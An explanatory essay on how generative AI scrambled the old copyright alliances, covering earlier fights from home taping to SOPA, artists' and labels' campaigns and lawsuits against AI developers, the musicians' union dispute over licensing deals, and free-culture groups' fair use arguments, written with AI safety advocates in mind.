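# How generative AI changed the old alliances over copyright, and what that means for AI safety advocates

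## Who stood with whom before generative AI

Copyright gives authors the right to decide who may copy their books, songs, films and computer programs. Authors usually sell or license that right, so many of the most valuable copyrights belong to publishers, record labels, film studios and news companies. These companies and their trade bodies, the rights-holder camp, have long pressed legislatures and courts for stronger copyright. Librarians, technology companies, many programmers, file sharers and a movement of scholars and activists have resisted them for different reasons.

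Generative AI upset this arrangement. To build systems that produce text, images, music or video, developers train them on enormous numbers of copied works, mostly without asking the owners. Some people who had argued for years for freer copying began to demand permission and payment, while AI companies took up legal arguments that librarians and remix artists had already made. At a University of Colorado conference in November 2025, Ben Sheffner, a lawyer for the film studios' trade body, the Motion Picture Association, said that AI had "scrambled a lot of the traditional alliances" (transcript in Silicon Flatirons, *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics*, 2026).

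The new alliances over copyright matter to AI safety advocates, who campaign mainly to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. They oppose some of the companies that authors and record labels are suing, and they have to decide whether to campaign with those authors and labels.

### The camps

Rights holders wanted to control copying and be paid for it. They also wanted the makers of copying machines, and later the operators of websites, to be held responsible for what their customers copied. For a long time they met little resistance. Herman, in *A Political History of DRM and Related Copyright Debates, 1987-2012*, found no organised opposition to expanding copyright in 1987. Within fifteen years, public intellectuals, sympathetic journalists and newly founded nonprofits had organised against it.

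The free-culture movement developed within that opposition. Its members want the law to limit copyright so that people can copy, remix and share more freely. Open-source developers overlapped with them but had a more practical aim. They publish software under licences that let anyone use, study, change and share it. These licences depend on copyright, because programmers can set conditions only on code they own.

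File sharers mostly wanted free music and films, and few had a political programme until the pirate parties wrote one. Sweden's Piratpartiet, founded in 2006, called for legal file sharing and noncommercial copying, an end to patents, and stronger privacy. When Swedish police raided the file-sharing site Pirate Bay in May 2006, supporters protested in the streets.

Technology companies wanted to sell recorders and run online services without paying for or policing what their customers copied. They were therefore often on the same side as the free-culture movement, though they were not part of it.

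Working artists never formed one bloc. They differed in whether they had kept or signed away their copyrights, and in whether they lived on royalties, wages or concerts. Even in the copyright fight of 1906, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Pirates and Posses*, the bandleader John Philip Sousa testified to Congress for musicians and Mark Twain for authors.

### Fair use and text and data mining

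Much of the argument was about fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for it. It helps the copier if the purpose is "transformative", meaning very different from the author's own, and a commercial purpose usually hurts. Suppose a viewer records a film from television to watch the next evening. The film is creative and the viewer copies all of it, which would ordinarily favour the studio. But the copying is private and earns no money, and the studio may be unable to show that it lost anything. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of recording as fair use in 1984, by five votes to four. Such close votes are one reason all sides put so much effort into the politics.

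A text and data mining exception is narrower and more predictable than fair use. It lets computers copy works without a licence in order to analyse them, though some versions allow the owner to opt out. A medical researcher might copy fifty thousand journal articles so that a program can look for drugs with similar side effects. The researcher knows beforehand that the copying is lawful, whereas someone who relies on fair use may find out only after a lawsuit. AI companies value both rules. In a 2025 submission quoted in Techdirt's *AI Is Making Many People Rethink Copyright*, Google told the US government that both "have been critical to enabling AI systems to learn from prior knowledge".

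### From home taping to the Internet Archive

In *Generative AI*, her keynote at the Colorado conference, the Berkeley law professor Pamela Samuelson (2025) compared the technology with earlier ones that had alarmed copyright owners. She began with a 1982 warning from David Ladd, then head of the US Copyright Office, that unauthorised copying had become "epidemic". Ladd had photocopiers, video recorders and home audio taping in mind.

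Publishers and author groups wanted a licence for every photocopy, and librarians and educators opposed them. A court ruled by four votes to three that librarians at the National Institutes of Health could copy journal articles for researchers. The Supreme Court divided four to four, which left the ruling in place. Congress then wrote an exemption for library research and left most other educational copying to fair use.

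Home taping brought the studios and the electronics industry into the copyright fight on opposite sides. Universal sued Sony, arguing that every viewer who taped a programme infringed copyright and that Sony contributed by selling the machine. Jack Valenti, the studios' chief lobbyist, compared the video recorder to the Boston Strangler. Sony had informal allies in its customers. About five million American households owned a recorder when the case reached the Supreme Court, and Sony's lawyer opened with that number. Congress could hardly discuss home taping. Samuelson told the conference that when the sponsor of a bill tried to, colleagues walked out so that too few members remained for a meeting.

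The record labels next went after digital audio tape, which made near-perfect copies. A government study had found that four in ten Americans over age ten taped music at home, so a ban on private copying was unrealistic. In the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, Congress allowed noncommercial copying and put a levy on the new machines and tapes to compensate copyright owners. The computer industry successfully lobbied to exclude hard drives. Music soon moved to hard drives, so the levy became almost irrelevant.

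A larger bargain followed in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Rights holders got broad rules against breaking digital locks. Internet and telephone companies got "safe harbours", which protect a service from liability for its users' infringements if it meets conditions such as removing material after a notice. Some librarians and consumers disliked the rules on locks but had to accept them.

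Napster, the music-sharing service, tested the limits of this settlement almost at once. The start-up and its millions of users stood against the record labels. The courts held Napster liable, partly because it ran a central index of the files, and later held the file-sharing company Grokster liable for encouraging users to infringe copyright.

People still dispute whether file sharing hurt the labels as badly as they said. Aram Sinnreich, now a communication scholar, was then a market researcher whose clients included the major labels. He found that Napster users were 45 per cent more likely than otherwise similar internet users to have increased their spending on music over the past year. He recalled in Colorado that the labels told him he was the devil. His survey does not prove that Napster caused the increase, since people who were growing more interested in music might both download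 and buy more. But Samuelson agreed that the claims of massive harm lacked proof, though she thought the industry had come closest to proving it with Napster.

Creative Commons licences let authors share their work without waiting for Congress to change the law. The law professor Lawrence Lessig and his allies wrote standard terms that an author can attach to a photograph, song or essay to let anyone copy it, sometimes on condition that they give credit or make no commercial use of it. Free-culture groups, many academics and some musicians adopted the licences. Rights holders had less to object to than with Napster, because each author gave away only their own rights. Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for limits on copyright, observed that Fortune 500 corporations were also using Creative Commons and open-source licences. A 2026 essay in ArtsJournal nevertheless counted Creative Commons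 among reform efforts that "made little headway" against the defenders of copyright. Both judgements seem right, since the licences spread widely but copyright law stayed the same.

#### The defeat of SOPA and PIPA

The two sides are best remembered for their fight in 2011 and 2012 over two bills, the House's Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the Senate's PROTECT IP Act (PIPA). The bills would have given prosecutors and copyright holders new powers against websites they suspected of infringement. Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013), in *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*, traced the dispute through 9,757 online stories. The bills initially had support from both parties, Hollywood, the recording industry and the US Chamber of Commerce. Their opponents included technology companies, nonprofits, venture capitalists, gaming sites and political groups ranging from Tea Party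 conservatives to liberals.

On 18 January 2012, Wikipedia shut down for a day to protest two copyright bills, SOPA and PIPA. Stereogum's *Trent Reznor, MGMT Oppose SOPA/PIPA In Letter To Congress* listed Google, Facebook and Tumblr among the other protesters. Herman's *The Fight over Digital Rights* reports that more than ten million people signed petitions and more than eight million tried to call Congress. Neither bill passed. Ed Black, a computer-industry lobbyist who had fought copyright expansion since the 1990s, told the Center for Media and Social Impact that he would have loved to have these internet users "in the room 20 years ago".

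Entertainment workers also took sides, though people often remember the episode as Hollywood against the internet. Unions of actors, directors, musicians, stage crew and truck drivers supported the bills. They represented more than 400,000 people, according to the Directors Guild of America's *Creative Community Joins Together in Support of the Stop Online Piracy Act* (2011). In a later letter, the unions said they were "greatly offended" by the suggestion that they were promoting censorship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood unions blast Google and urge Senate support for PIPA* (2012). Other artists opposed the bills. Trent Reznor, Neil Gaiman, OK Go, MGMT and the comedian Aziz Ansari signed a letter, which the musician Amanda Palmer posted on her site, asking Congress not to let the open internet become "collateral damage". The signatories said that many artists relied on the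 internet to promote and distribute their work, though film crews paid from studio budgets had less reason to see it that way.

The victory was also easier than it looked. Benkler and colleagues warned that it might not happen again, because the subject interested people who were good with technology and the protesters only had to block a bill in a system that offers many chances to do so.

#### Two fights over scanned books

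Google had meanwhile scanned millions of library books and let people search them and see short snippets. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, sued, and the publishers' association was on the same side. The opponents then proposed a settlement that would have made them partners. Google would have sold subscriptions to every book whose owner did not opt out, kept 37 per cent of the revenue and passed 63 per cent to a registry for copyright owners. The court refused to approve the settlement, and the case went on to a ruling on fair use.

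Google won. The courts found its search index highly transformative and dismissed the authors' argument about lost licence fees as speculative. They also ruled for HathiTrust, a digital library of millions of books that let researchers search the texts and gave access to people who could not read print.

Hachette and other publishers sued the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, over "controlled digital lending", in which a library scans a printed book it owns and lends the scan to one reader at a time. The courts held that this was not fair use, although Google had won its own fair use case over scanned books. Free-culture advocates thought the Archive was doing what libraries have always done. Samuelson explained that the Archive's borrowers read the whole book, whereas users of Google's index mostly found out which book to look for. Google, the richer defendant, therefore had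 the stronger legal argument.

### How Samuelson placed generative AI

Samuelson drew a few rules from these cases. Courts look hard for evidence of market harm, and a large number of copies does not prove it. An owner's willingness to sell a licence does not by itself oblige the copier to buy one, because otherwise every unlicensed use would count as a lost sale and fair use would disappear.

In her view, training an AI model resembles Google Books more than Napster. Taping and file sharing gave people whole works to enjoy, while training analyses the relations among words or parts of images. She saw two complications. Some developers had taken books from shadow libraries, websites that offer free copies of copyrighted works without permission. And some plaintiffs could argue market dilution, the theory that AI output harms authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if it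 copies nothing from theirs.

The journalist Sarah Jeong, who spoke on the panel after her, rejected the comparison. Jeong argued that the older fair use rulings protected things that gave value to human beings, and that any layperson can see the difference between Google Books and ChatGPT even if the law has trouble stating it. Annemarie Bridy, a copyright lawyer at Google, replied that new technologies have historically seemed frightening when the suit began, but that people had found ordinary uses for them by the time the appeals ended. Google has an obvious stake in that view, but video recorders and Google Books both fit it. Napster fits it less well. Sheffner credited the courts that shut Napster down with making room for Spotify, while Samuelson called Spotify Napster's child.

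Samuelson observes that journal publishers fought photocopying, studios fought the video recorder and record labels fought digital tape, each largely on its own, while generative AI alarmed all of them at once. It therefore gave publishers, labels, studios and individual artists a common opponent, which no earlier machine had done.

### Cracks in the old alliances

Many musicians and writers had long distrusted both the companies that sold their work and the websites that distributed it. Six major record labels had become three, which left artists with fewer buyers. Xiyin Tang, a law professor who grew up with Napster, said that her generation had thought of fair use as an individual's defence against labels and studios. People who posted videos on early YouTube were mostly amateurs, but many later tried to make a living there and came to resent opaque algorithms, lost advertising income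 and unfair revenue splits.

The free-culture side had never been as independent as it appeared in its own account, either. Sinnreich, who testified as an expert in several fair use cases, said that technology companies had often backed the individual remix artists in court. He described the conflict as an economic contest between Northern and Southern California. Such support does not make the artists' arguments wrong, but their common front with the companies against the labels could hide quite different motives.

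Rights holders also relied on fair use whenever it suited them. Jaszi (2004) told a congressional committee that Disney could never have made its films of old fairy tales without it. News organisations depended on it so heavily that Sheffner, who favoured strong copyright, used to be "the odd man out" among their lawyers. Sinnreich once testified for Fox News, whose politics he detests, because its presenters had posted memes that used a copyrighted photograph.

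Business ties had also made the division between Hollywood and Silicon Valley less clear. YouTube built a system that lets copyright owners find and block copies of their works, and most of the big studios signed deals with YouTube. Netflix, which had begun as a distributor, became a producer and joined the Motion Picture Association.

Perhaps the greatest weakness was indifference. Meredith Rose, a lawyer at Public Knowledge, told the conference that very few people care about fair use except when it affects something else that matters to them. She has worked with Idaho potato farmers who wanted to repair their own tractors and ran into copyright rules on digital locks. A coalition of such people can be large, as it was in 2012. But many of its members never held a general view about copyright, so they could later join the other side without changing their minds.

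### Four possible causes of a realignment

Someone who argued against strong copyright in 2012 could have come to argue for it by 2025 in at least four ways, and each should leave different evidence.

One possible explanation is that material interests changed, and a person or company now stands to lose money from copying that was once harmless or useful to them. News companies look like a clear case. Their lawyers defended fair use when reporters needed it, but several publishers sued AI companies once chatbots threatened their traffic. If this explanation is right, positions on copyright should change with income, and companies that expect to gain from AI should change their positions less or not at all.

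A person whose beliefs have changed now thinks the old case for free copying was mistaken. They should also have second thoughts about disputes that don't involve an AI company, such as the one over the Internet Archive's lending.

On one account, a person who changes sides still wants to protect the weak against the strong, but now sees a different party as the strong one. Rose described this reversal in Colorado, saying that people used to regard fair use as the individual's protection against a more powerful company and now regard individual copyright claims that way. If so, we would expect the same person to defend a fan who claims fair use for a remix and to object when Meta makes the same legal argument.

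A *side payment* is a concession that gives one member of a coalition what it wants so that it stops supporting the others. The exclusion of hard drives in 1992 was one, and the safe harbours of 1998 arguably were too. A likely sign of a side payment is that a group goes quiet after winning something specific, while allies who won nothing keep campaigning.

Two theories, one from political science and one from economics, give different reasons to expect, or not to expect, such movement. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) describes politics as a contest between groups who share beliefs and coordinate what they do. Members hold most firmly to their basic values, then to their "policy core" beliefs about the subject in dispute, and give up details first. The framework therefore predicts that allies and opponents in major controversies stay much the same for a decade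 or so. It also predicts a "devil shift", in which people exaggerate their opponents' power and malice. Valenti's strangler comparison and the labels' reply to Sinnreich both fit that description.

If the framework is right, changed beliefs should be the rarest of the four causes, and some apparent converts will turn out to have changed their minds only about details. But the evidence for the stability it predicts is mixed, since studies have found both loyal members and defectors. The framework may also not apply here. Ingold, Fischer and Varone (2025) point out that people may not yet have settled beliefs on a new issue, so it is unclear how they find their allies. The two sides disagree about whether AI training is a new issue or the latest round of the copyright wars.

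Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how people with no beliefs in common can support the same rule. Baptists wanted the law to close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted it because it shut down their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could give the Baptists' reason in public while also gaining the support of bootleggers, who had money at stake. Copyright has had such pairs on both sides. In 2012, Hollywood unions spoke for the livelihoods of stagehands while the studios protected their revenue. On the other side, Wikipedia's volunteers protested for free knowledge on the same day as Google.

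Yandle's pairs need to agree only on the rule. They can come together quickly when a technology changes what each of them wants, and a side payment can split them just as quickly, because nothing else holds them together. Allies who share core beliefs should be harder to buy off. But a news company that is losing readers to a chatbot may also sincerely come to believe that copying is unjust, and an observer can't tell from its public statements whether the belief or the commercial interest came first. Its behavior the next time one of its own reporters needs fair use would be better evidence.

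## How artists and record labels came to campaign together

In 2022 several companies released image generators, programs that turn a written description into a picture within seconds. The developers had trained the programs on pictures from the web, and many artists feared that clients would use image generators instead of hiring them. Illustrators soon sued, and at first no record label or film studio joined them.

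### The illustrators' suit

In January 2023 the illustrators Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI and Midjourney, which made image generators, and DeviantArt, which ran a website where artists showed their work. They brought a class action, asking to represent every artist in the same position. Illustrators often keep the copyright in their pictures, so they could sue in their own names. Many recording artists can't, because a label owns their recordings.

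In October 2023, Judge William Orrick let the artists pursue their claim that Stability infringed copyright by training on their works. He dismissed most of their other claims but allowed the artists to rewrite them. According to Fenwick's *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*, he doubted that every picture a model produces infringes copyright merely because the training did.

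The artists did better in August 2024. They argued that the finished model is itself an unlawful copy because it contains their pictures in a transformed state, so anyone who distributes the model also distributes the pictures. Orrick found this plausible. JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, explains that the argument depends on whether the model contains the pictures in some form, a question Orrick left for later. He also let the artists pursue a complaint that Midjourney had used their names and distinctive styles in a way that might suggest they endorsed it. But he wrote, in a passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024), that they could not claim a whole genre such as "gritty fantasy paintings".

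The suit has moved slowly since then. By January 2026 it had eight plaintiffs and a fourth defendant, the video company Runway, according to the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026). In September 2026 Orrick gave the artists more time, over Stability's opposition. He will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether they may represent a class and whether he can decide the claims without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). By then the artists will have waited more than four and a half years to learn whether training on their pictures was lawful. Orrick has not set a trial date.

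Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are now suing Midjourney too, so artists who draw for the studios have the same opponent as their employers. The studios' interests are not quite the same as the artists', however. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their own use of AI.

### A coalition that the record industry founded

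Two months after the illustrators sued, artists gained a much larger organisation, the Human Artistry Campaign. It launched in March 2023 at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, with more than forty member groups. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record labels, and the National Music Publishers' Association had formed it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Cyndi Lauper, Bonnie Raitt and other artists join AI licensing campaign*.

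Most of the other founding members already belonged to the rights-holder camp or had worked with it. RIAA's *Human Artistry Campaign Launches, Announces AI Principles* (2023) lists the book publishers' trade body, the Authors Guild, and the musicians' and actors' unions. The unions had supported SOPA in 2011, and the Authors Guild had fought Google over scanned books. Another founding member, the Concept Art Association, was less familiar in copyright politics. It represents artists who design characters and settings for films and games, some of the people image generators threatened most directly.

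Visual artists had good reason to join such a coalition. When the Graphic Artists Guild ran its own campaign in 2026, with the Concept Art Association taking part, supporters sent Congress about 650 emails. The Copyright Alliance, which represents a much broader range of rights holders and individual creators, reported more than 8,600 letters from a similar appeal. Both figures come from the Alliance's *How Creators and Creative Industries Are Pushing Back Against AI Theft*.

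The Human Artistry Campaign opposed any new copyright exemption for AI developers in the fourth of its seven principles, but it did not ask anyone to stop building AI. Its first principle described synthesizers and drum machines as earlier technologies that had helped musicians, and presented AI as the next.

The third principle mattered most to the alliance's later history. It would require developers to get permission from "the copyright owner" to train on a work, and from performers to use their voices or likenesses. A label that owned a recording could therefore license it for training without the consent of a guitarist who had played on it for a fee, as long as nobody cloned the guitarist's voice or likeness. The musicians' union agreed to this wording along with the labels, and three years later it was suing two of those labels over this kind of case.

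### Newton-Rex's one sentence

Ed Newton-Rex, a British composer, came to the dispute from inside the AI industry. He co-founded the music-generation company Jukedeck, which TikTok's owner ByteDance bought in 2019. He later ran the audio division of Stability AI, which the illustrators were suing. He resigned in 2023 because Stability relied on fair use to train on works it had not licensed.

In October 2024 he published a one-sentence statement that described unlicensed training as "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods" of the people behind the works and called for an end to it. Akers (2024), in *Artists Amoako Boafo, Hans Haacke and Deborah Butterfield among thousands to sign*, reported about 20,000 signatures within days, including those of the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, the actor Julianne Moore and all five members of Radiohead. The Concept Art Association and the Human Artistry Campaign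 also signed.

Newton-Rex also rejected the compromise that governments were considering, which would let developers use any work unless its owner opted out. He said that he had run such schemes for AI companies, and that even in the best of them most people missed the chance to opt out. He wanted developers to ask permission first, and later made the same demand in the British campaigns against a copyright exception for AI training.

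The sentence was easy to sign because it was so short. Signatories didn't have to agree on whether the artist or the company that owned the work should grant the licence, or on how the two should divide the money.

### "Stealing Isn't Innovation"

The Human Artistry Campaign launched its best-known action on 22 January 2026. Hundreds of artists posted the same banner of grey static on social media, and newspapers ran full-page advertisements with the slogan "Stealing Isn't Innovation". script.ie's *Human Artistry Campaign* (2026) describes the New York Times and other media organisations as partners.

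It is less clear who paid for the campaign's newspaper ads. In a press release that the musicians' newsletter Allegro printed as *"Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign launches* (2026), the organisers wrote that "major news outlets deployed full-page ads", but did not say whether they had bought the space or received it free. The newspapers had their own reasons to donate space. A. G. Sulzberger, publisher of the New York Times, said his paper was supporting the campaign to fight the "systematic theft of our work by AI companies".

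News outlets counted about 700 signatories at first, and the number soon passed 1,000. The signatories included Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett, R.E.M., Questlove, and the novelists Jonathan Franzen and George Saunders. Two photographers' associations joined, according to PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign* (2026). Sony Music also endorsed the campaign.

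One of the bands on the list, MGMT, had also signed the 2012 letter against SOPA and PIPA. The two positions are compatible because the letter opposed new powers against websites, while the 2026 declaration opposed copying by AI companies. A musician who wanted fans to share links freely in 2012 could object to both without changing any belief about copyright.

The campaign demanded that developers buy licences and that creators keep the right to refuse AI training. It targeted members of Congress who were considering an exemption for AI training. The organisers also appealed to patriotism, writing that without payment artists would produce less, developers would have to train on the output of other models, and their models would deteriorate, endangering "America's AI superiority". That argument offers little support to people who want AI development to slow down, because the organisers were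 recommending licensing as a way to keep American models ahead.

#### The charge of copyright maximalism

A month later, Hogg and Garcia (2026), in *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic*, accused the organisers of using artists to advance an old corporate agenda. Luke Hogg works for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Nick Garcia for Public Knowledge. They called the RIAA and the Authors Guild "copyright maximalists" and said the rules these groups favoured had mainly benefited labels and publishers. They gave the example of Universal Music, which once had YouTube remove a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing because a Prince song was playing in the background.

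They also objected to the campaign's main cause in Congress, the NO FAKES Act. The bill would give people a digital replica right, which is legal control over AI imitations of their voice or likeness. Hogg and Garcia feared that people would sign away this right to entertainment companies in ten-year licences.

Hogg and Garcia's most useful criticism was that the word "theft" covers acts that raise different legal problems, such as scraping a website against its owner's wishes, copying a book to train a model, and selling a model that reproduces a song. In a case against Anthropic, a federal judge had found that training on books was fair use but still held the company to account for taking millions of them from pirate sources. Hogg and Garcia also predicted that requiring a licence for all training would mostly benefit companies with huge catalogues and technology companies rich enough to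 pay for them, while small labels, start-ups and most working artists would gain little.

Keith Kupferschmid, who heads the Copyright Alliance, replied in IPWatchdog's *A Response to Opposition of the 'Stealing Isn't Innovation' Campaign*. He dismissed the two groups as "tech-aligned proxies" for "Big AI" but offered no evidence that AI companies had directed them. Public Knowledge had campaigned for limits on copyright long before ChatGPT, so its position can be explained without AI companies' influence. Kupferschmid was more persuasive when he pointed out that the campaign was about training, not deepfakes, and that the critics' examples of abuse dated from 2007 and 2014.

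He also argued that concern for small artists is a reason to require licences. If training needs no licence, he wrote, independent artists have "nothing to offer in a negotiation". He believes that practical ways to license many small works at once already exist but cannot be used until developers accept that they have to pay.

Both predictions could come true. A licensing rule may be the only way for an independent illustrator to earn anything from AI training, and most of the money may still go to large companies. Kupferschmid's claim that individual creators and creative companies "have never been more united" is less convincing, because the musicians' union sued Universal and Warner three months later.

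### A coalition that artists founded

By contrast, eighteen artists started the Creators Coalition on AI in December 2025, including the director Daniel Kwan, the producer Jonathan Wang and the actors Natasha Lyonne and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. The unions of directors, actors, screenwriters and stage crew supported it. Its founders want an advisory committee for the whole entertainment industry that would agree on definitions, standards and protections for work that involves AI.

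The coalition has four aims. It shares the first, consent and payment for data, with the Human Artistry Campaign. The others are to protect jobs, with plans for workers whose jobs change; to guard against misuse and deepfakes; and to preserve people's part in creative work. An actor or stagehand who owns no copyright therefore has as much reason to join as a novelist. The coalition also appeals to anyone worried that technology is outpacing human safety, which brings it closer to the 2024 Hollywood letter supporting a California AI safety bill.

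Gordon-Levitt told the Los Angeles Times that the threat came from the "unethical business practices" of big AI companies, not generative AI itself. He hoped for public pressure, possibly lawsuits, and eventually legislation. So far the coalition has a programme and famous supporters, but it is hard to judge how much power it has over studios that may prefer to set their own rules.

### What the licences gave artists

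Universal, Sony and Warner sued two song generators, Suno and Udio, in June 2024 for training on their recordings. In October 2025 Universal settled with Udio and agreed to build a licensed music service with it. Warner made a similar deal with Udio soon afterwards and settled with Suno in November. When the artists' declaration appeared in January 2026, Universal and Sony were still suing Suno.

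The labels broke no promise to their allies by signing these deals, because the Human Artistry Campaign had asked for licences from the beginning and the declaration praised AI companies that bought them. Film studios and newspapers took the same view. According to Particle News, the organisers cited Disney's multi-year agreement with OpenAI as an example. In June 2026 Sulzberger accused AI companies of "brazen theft" but thought it reasonable for publishers to sign deals with them if they did so carefully, Henriksson reported in *NYT's Sulzberger condemns AI giants for 'brazen theft of intellectual property'*. The trouble between artists and labels began over what the artists would get from the deals.

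Artists' right to refuse depends on what the AI company does with the music. Udio's planned service would let users remix songs or replace a singer's voice with a clone of someone else's. According to Complete Music Update's *US musicians' union sues Universal and Warner over AI deals* (2026), the labels plan to ask singers before allowing clones of their voices, and songwriters before allowing remixes. But they apparently intend to include their whole catalogues in the model's training data without asking anyone. The music site mxdwn, however, describes the deals as covering only artists who opted in. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, because the labels haven't told even the musicians' union which recordings they licensed.

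Merlin, which licenses music for independent labels, made a deal with Udio two days before the January declaration. The deal covers only labels that opt in, and the money is meant to reach both labels and artists. This gives small labels a choice that the major labels seem to have kept for themselves, though a musician on a participating label may still have no say.

Singers already had some protection from a 2024 contract between the major labels and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, which also represents singers. It was the labels' first collectively bargained agreement on AI. Under the terms in SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025), a label must give a singer 48 hours' notice of a session to make a digital replica and pay for the session as work. If the label releases a track with a wholly synthetic voice, it must pay streaming royalties into a fund for performers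 as though a human had sung. The contract covers replicas and artificial voices, so it is little help to a violinist whose recording has been used to train an AI model.

#### The musicians sue

The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), a founding member of the Human Artistry Campaign, sued Universal and Warner in June 2026. The union represents 70,000 musicians, many of whom play on recordings they do not own. In 2024 the labels had warned a court that AI music would dilute the royalties paid to artists. The union complained that the labels had since licensed the same recordings to the same AI companies and paid the musicians nothing.

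The case depends on a clause in the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, the contract that sets musicians' pay on major-label recordings. If a label uses a recording in a way the agreement does not cover, called a "new use", it must pay the musicians what they would have earned for a new session recorded for that purpose, at the rate in the union agreement for such work. No union agreement sets a rate for AI training, so Warner told the court that the clause "has nothing to point to" and that the company owes nothing.

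The union called this reading "nonsensical". As Complete Music Update's *AFM insists 'new use' clause in its musicians agreement applies to AI* (2026) explains, the two sides agreed on the clause in 1999 so that labels could reuse recordings in ways nobody had yet thought of, provided they paid the musicians. A rule that exempts every use without an existing rate would exempt most new technologies. The union added that people will stream AI songs and put them in videos, uses that already have rates. The union's historical argument seems persuasive, but the labels also have a practical point, because a court that ordered payment would have to find a rate to apply.

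In October the AFM took the dispute to the public with a campaign called "Human Made, Human Paid". The union wants musicians to be able to refuse AI training, receive credit and get a share of the licensing money. Independent musicians had separately petitioned the union to win them the right to consent to AI training or, if it could not, to let them organise outside the union.

Directors have also begun to press their studios, though with a different complaint. Christopher Nolan, president of the Directors Guild of America, said in November 2026 that the guild was "holding the studios to account for protecting their copyrights". Directors rarely own their films, but their later payments depend on what the studios earn from those films. *Christopher Nolan, Human Made Human Paid*, published on the artists' rights blog The Trichordist, connects his remarks with the musicians' dispute and argues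 that a licence for a recording does not include the identity of the person who played on it. The blog is a founding member of the Human Artistry Campaign, so this criticism of the labels came from within the alliance.

The licences resemble side payments, but they have only partly ended the labels' opposition. Although Warner dropped its lawsuits against Suno and Udio, the labels' trade body kept campaigning with artists against unlicensed training. It had a commercial reason to do so, because a licence is worth more if the law requires developers to buy one. AI companies have thus ended some of the lawsuits with money, but the payments have not ended the lobbying or changed how capable or dangerous their models are.

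### Workers or owners

In *Labor not property*, the Melbourne legal scholars Parker and Goldenfein (2025) argued that artists had chosen the wrong fight. They asked, "Are we all just Metallica now?", recalling a time when musicians and file sharers saw copyright as the problem and Metallica, the heavy-metal band that sued Napster, as the villain.

Copyright protects a particular song or recording, they explained, but not a rhythm, genre or style. A song generator analyses millions of recordings to learn general patterns, such as how drumbeats differ between country and hip-hop. If developers must pay record labels for those patterns, the labels will in effect own what generations of musicians created together. Copyright had already served many of those musicians badly by letting white performers take the style of Black blues and gospel musicians without paying them, as long as they didn't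 copy particular lyrics or melodies.

The scholars doubted that the money could be divided fairly. Paying per recording would give Joy Division, who made few records, less than their many imitators. Paying by streams would give the ten most popular artists in the world about 36 per cent of the money. A label or streaming platform could also make consent to AI training a condition of doing business.

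Their claim about owning genres goes too far. If developers needed a licence to copy recordings, any human musician could still play the blues, and developers could still train on recordings whose owners agreed. Their account of the labels' motives has held up better. In September 2025 they called the labels' hostility to AI companies a "temporary blip", and Universal settled with Udio the following month.

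They proposed that artists demand minimum pay and conditions as workers, and perhaps a public wage partly funded by AI companies. Screenwriters had already won limits on how studios use AI by striking in 2023. The United Musicians and Allied Workers (UMAW), a group that grew out of musicians' anger at streaming platforms, wants platforms to refuse AI-generated tracks and wants Congress to make platforms pay human recording artists directly. These payments would bypass the labels, so artists would receive them even if they didn't own their recordings.

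Kupferschmid's reply to Hogg and Garcia, that an artist without copyright has nothing to withhold, is especially true of freelance illustrators. Andersen and Ortiz can't strike against Midjourney, because they never worked for it, but they can sue it for using pictures they own. A session musician, by contrast, has a union and a contract with the label but no copyright in the recording.

Even the session musician's claim depends partly on copyright. The AFM is asking for a share of what Suno and Udio paid for licences, and AI companies will have much less reason to buy licences if courts decide that training is fair use. But the labels' copyright alone has brought the union's members no money from these deals. The union was due to resume talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records on 3 November 2026, and wanted a new contract that would let musicians refuse AI training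 even when the label agrees to it.

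## How free-culture groups divided over AI training

Free-culture groups, some of which fought the record labels in the 2000s, mostly agree with Google and Meta about the law of AI training, although they want far more regulation of other kinds. They oppose requiring AI developers to buy licences, partly because they predicted that labels would keep the money. The musicians' union now accuses Universal and Warner of doing this. The groups disagree among themselves about whether creators should be able to refuse uses that the law allows.

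### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's case

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has fought rights holders in court for decades. For example, it represented a mother after Universal had her video of her toddler dancing removed from YouTube.

EFF's argument about AI begins with what developers copy during training and why. They download an enormous number of whole works but want only the patterns that software finds in them, such as which words tend to appear together. EFF's *Search Engines, AI, And The Long Fight Over Fair Use* (2026) describes the purpose as extracting "statistical relationships" that let the model produce something new. Since copyright doesn't cover facts, ideas or a general style, EFF thinks authors have no claim to most of what a model learns from their work.

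The developer still made copies, and EFF defends those as fair use. American courts have let search engines copy web pages to index them, for much the same reasons they allowed Google's index of books. EFF thinks training is the same kind of use. It relies on the judge in the authors' suit against Anthropic, who found training highly transformative.

The comparison is weaker when the model's output competes with the works it learned from. An index helps people find a song, but a song generator gives them a substitute for it. Two days after the Anthropic ruling, Judge Chhabria decided a similar case in Meta's favour but took market dilution much more seriously. Samuelson told the Silicon Flatirons conference that Chhabria predicted developers would lose if authors brought evidence of such dilution.

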